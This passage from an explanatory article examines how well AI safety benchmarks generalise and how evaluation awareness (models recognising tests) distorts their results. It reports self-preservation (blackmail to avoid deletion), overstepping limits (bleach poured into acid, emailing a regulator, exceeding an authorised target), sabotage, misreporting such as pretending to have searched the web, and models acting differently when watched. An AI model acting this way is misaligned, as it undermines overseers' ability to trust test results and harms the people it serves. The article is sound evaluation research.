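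*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, so a small panel is less of a concern. It grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as refusal or bias. Rankings from safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated weakly, and sometimes not at all. A shared scoring method was a better predictor of agreement between rankings than a shared concept. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response tests of refusal.

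All of these benchmarks use single prompts. The groups are broad, so two tests of "refusal" may have different aims. Desai and colleagues argue that weak correlations need not be a sign of poor construction, citing the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Safety may be similar. But if two benchmarks with the same label can measure different things, a shared label is not enough to make one a held-out domain for the other.

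This may be only a difference of degree, since NLI corpora also differed in format and researchers compared them anyway. Agent tests do agree when they differ in little more than their scenarios. Li and colleagues compared model rankings across AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office settings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was between .76 and .92, and reversing all the rankings would not change it. Harm scores on AgentHarm's public and private tasks also put the seven models that attempted both sets without a jailbreak in almost the same order (ρ = .93).

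### What a held-out safety test would need

These comparisons hold much constant, but the same people wrote both sets of tasks, so both may reflect any habits those writers have. A proper held-out test would keep the risk, the scorer and the agent's permissions the same but take its scenarios from a new source.

The risk has to match quite closely. In *On Task, Off Track*, attacks with fixed targets in AgentDojo succeeded 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5. When the attacks aimed for an incorrect outcome close to the user's own task, the rates were 13.7% and 3.4%, so the gap between the models depended on the kind of target even within a single benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) can isolate such a change because it runs 13 models on the same four AgentDojo settings, with identical rules for judging success,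 and changes only the attack surface.

Permissions matter because an agent can do harm only with the tools it has. Of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue, 26 restrict agents' tools, which Li and colleagues say makes it hard to tell whether an agent is safe or just lacks the power to do harm. If the insurer's assistant can email anyone in one test and only approved contacts in the other, it will look safer in the second regardless of what it has learned.

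Scores on the new scenarios should also separate refusal from failure, because the overall score can stay nearly the same while the rates of both change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score was 13.5% on AgentHarm's public tasks and 12.0% on the private ones. But the model refused 85% of the public tasks and 74% of the private ones, and its harm score on the tasks it did not refuse fell from 91% to 37%. Perhaps the private tasks were harder, or the refusal judge missed some partial refusals.

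Finally, the tester needs to know whether the new scenarios are harder. Koh and colleagues checked this for wheat images by training a second model on data that included the test regions. With agents, a tester can run the same model before and after safety training. Suppose the insurer trains its assistant on scenarios from one language model, then tests it on scenarios that claims staff wrote, with the same company rules, tools and outbox check. In an invented result, the assistant handles 50% of the generated scenarios and 45% of the staff's before training, and 90% and 55% afterwards. The gap grows from 5 points to 35. The additional 30 points are the part of the improvement that did not carry over to the staff's scenarios, and the tester should investigate whether artifacts explain them.

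## Tests that the model recognises as tests

Suppose the insurer's assistant can tell that both the generated scenarios and the claims staff's scenarios are tests. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The assistant might behave well in both sets of scenarios and badly in a real office. Scenarios from a new source would not expose the problem, because they are tests too.

### A cue that predicts the setting

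In SNLI, the word "nobody" predicts the label "contradiction". A sign that an office is fake, such as a folder with only three documents, doesn't predict the right answer, because it is there whether the request is permitted or forbidden. The agent can infer from it that this is probably a test, and might respond by being more careful, by treating the scene as a game, or by carrying on as before.

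A partial-input baseline cannot find this kind of cue, because it only detects parts of the input that differ between labels. The tester has to compare test inputs with real ones, much as Fomin's classifier distinguished one dataset's prompts from another's.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made this comparison at OpenAI and tried to build a test with fewer giveaways. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and picked user messages at random. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the result of a tool call. They used the share of replies with each kind to forecast how often it would occur after release.

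To measure evaluation awareness, researchers compared GPT-5.2's replies in real traffic, replayed conversations and traditional tests. The traditional tests included alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as scheming or cheating at a task.

| Measure | Real traffic | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the record a test | 5.38% | at least 98.9% |
| The reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% |
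| The reasoning concerns how others oversee the model ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% |

In replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The copies that identified traditional tests seemed to rely mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replays have few of these cues because real users wrote the messages for a real purpose. Some real traffic also looks like a test, mainly when users try out the model or ask for help with schoolwork.

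When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replays predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the replay software and the real product.

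### What a replay cannot reproduce

Each replay covers only one reply, so it leaves out how the user would have responded to the new model. Tools are a bigger difficulty because a coding agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Without extra resources, its simulated runs passed as real in 11.6% of comparisons with real ones. When the simulator had the original record, a copy of the code from that date, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if simulated and real runs were indistinguishable. A convincing tool reply can still misstate the environment, as EnvSimBench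 found.

Rare failures are also likely to escape. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a random sample of one million contains it is

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%.

A larger sample of past conversations would help with that, but it would do little to test abilities the old assistant lacked. If the insurer's old assistant could not send email, its conversations contain few situations in which the new one might email Maria Lindt's file to the wrong person. Testers still have to invent scenarios for such cases, and models recognise invented scenarios most easily.

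### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Recognising a test affects a model's safety score only if it changes what the model does. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as a request to light a candle that stands under a curtain. Each of the 11 tasks came in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others.

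DeepSeek's expressions of suspicion were most common in chat, where it rarely did anything unsafe anyway, so the gap may not mean that suspicion made the model safer.

| Setting | Runs with voiced suspicion | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imagined robot | 61% | 2% |
| Chat as the robot | 43% | 1% |
| Camera image | 33% | 21% |
| Written plan of robot commands | 57% | 49% |
| Step-by-step control, text | 9% | 48% |
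| Step-by-step control, simulator | 29% | 80% |

If suspicion had no effect within any setting, then by Alt's counts the runs with voiced suspicion would have been unsafe about 28% of the time and the others about 37%. The mix of settings therefore explains nearly two thirds of DeepSeek's 15-point gap. For Qwen3.8-27B, it explains the whole gap (57% against 63%). The rest of DeepSeek's gap could be an effect of suspicion, or an obvious hazard might both arouse suspicion and make the model refuse.

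Alt sees no systematic effect of test awareness on outcomes. In one run, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then decided that it was probably meant to carry out the instruction, and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar ambiguity in Gemini. It used three sets of scenarios, including one in which an agent can blackmail an executive to avoid deletion. When Gemini's reasoning clearly treated the scene as artificial, its rate of unethical behaviour was barely lower than usual. It behaved better when it interpreted the scene as a safety test or a trap, and worse when it interpreted it as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The team has no direct evidence that these interpretations caused the behaviour. If they did, the rate of misbehaviour in a test could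 be higher or lower than in real use, so testers could not treat it as an upper or lower bound. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) therefore recommends reporting what kind of test a model suspects, as well as how often it suspects one.

Experiments that change the model's reasoning provide better causal evidence, but their results differ too. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff started models' reasoning with prewritten text and found that voiced awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that voiced awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS, a test of dangerous requests. Google DeepMind's team also cites evidence from Anthropic that Claude Opus misbehaved more when researchers altered its internal activations to reduce voiced awareness. The alteration may also have had other effects.

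### What a model does not voice

Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test misses any suspicion that is left out of the reasoning or appears only in reasoning the tester cannot see. In SayDo, DeepSeek returned its complete reasoning, Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries, and GPT-6 Astra returned reasoning in 75 of its 640 hazardous runs. Fable's 0% rate of stated suspicion is therefore not comparable with DeepSeek's 39%.

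*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without saying they suspected a test, so a tester who relied on such statements would have missed the change.

Asking a model directly whether a record is a test has the opposite weakness, because it can overstate how aware the model was during the original run. In the alignment tests, copies of GPT-5.2 identified nearly every record as a test, but most of the original reasoning did not mention alignment testing. In some of those runs the model may have suspected a test without saying so, and in others it may not have considered the question until asked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that their results were barely correlated.

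### More realistic scenarios

An artificial scenario can look like a test because the environment is unconvincing or because the task is unusual. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They adapted Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario for another and plays its user and tools. They gave Petri ordinary tasks from their own staff's coding sessions and asked three Claude models from 2025 to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

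The same environment looked much more like a test when the task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable, and that the test can still be valid if a real task of that kind would look just as much like a test.

Newer models are better at telling simulated records from real ones. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the model under test criticise each simulated message and choose the most realistic version. They then showed the model a simulated record and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the simulated record 26% of the time, up from 10% without the revisions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure rose from 2% to 7%. The revisions required extra computation at every turn, and both rates remained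 well below the 50% expected if the models could not tell the records apart.

The revisions also made the scenarios subtler and slower and removed some of the original temptations. In the original scenarios, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was often a drastic step, such as emailing a regulator, after it had found documented wrongdoing and could reach nobody in charge. The realistic versions did not put it in that position, and its overall score for worrying behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose, partly because it went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, though it had refused blunt ones. Neither change in score shows how the model would have behaved in the same situation if it had been less suspicious that it was being tested.

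The same uncertainty affects results from Gram, a tool that Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) built to test Gemini agents for sabotage. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that making the environments more realistic and nudging the model less to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. If Gemini had been hiding a tendency to sabotage when it recognised a test, more realism should have raised the rate. But fewer nudges would lower the rate whether or not the model recognised the test, so the result does not isolate the effect of realism.

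### What developers report about current models

Developers describe models' awareness of being tested in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic withheld full results from its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 on blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in those tests to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025).

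Later models still sometimes recognise tests as tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos 5. The model did not always voice this awareness or reasoning. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

A new OpenAI test checks whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Astra's result shows that it can stay within the limits in these tasks, but how well the result predicts behaviour elsewhere depends partly on whether Astra recognised the test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings,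 and that readers should consider the lack of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Whether paired edits are enough

Evaluation awareness may be another shortcut, with an agent responding to a fake office as an image classifier responds to the grass behind a cow. A tester could then change the suspicious detail, keep the task the same and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did with the tags around injected text. If it does change, and a placebo edit has no such effect, the tester has good evidence that the detail mattered.

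A result of no change is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent takes a share *q* of runs for tests and acts unsafely in a share *s* of those and a share *d* of the others. Its unsafe rate is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

Let *q* be the share of runs that the agent takes to be tests, *s* its unsafe rate in those runs, and *d* its unsafe rate in the rest. An edit that lowers *q* from *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>2</sub> changes the overall unsafe rate by (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>)(*d* − *s*). Suppose *s* is 2% and *d* is 40%. The tester fills the empty outbox, but the agent still notices other signs of a test, so *q* falls only from 99% to 95%. The overall unsafe rate rises from 2.4% to 3.9%, and the tester may conclude that realism hardly matters. In a real office where *q* is 5%, the rate would be 38.1%.

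An edit can also arouse suspicion. Haiku blocked more steps when Demirkiran and Ernstberger replaced tool names with meaningless codes, and an agent might treat such codes as evidence of tampering. The tester would then be measuring the agent's reaction to the edit.

Testers can reduce both problems by measuring whether the edit changed how much the scene looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also recommends varying the templates and including control edits that should have no effect. But those checks depend on imperfect measures of awareness, and they cannot produce a version that the agent believes is real.

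Evaluators can build most of a test from real records. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE (2026), which replays an agent's real session and adds a test request at the end. An insurer could test its assistant the same way, by replaying an ordinary morning's work and then adding a request to send a customer's file to a garage. The assistant might still find the request suspicious, but it would have the same reason for suspicion if a real employee asked.
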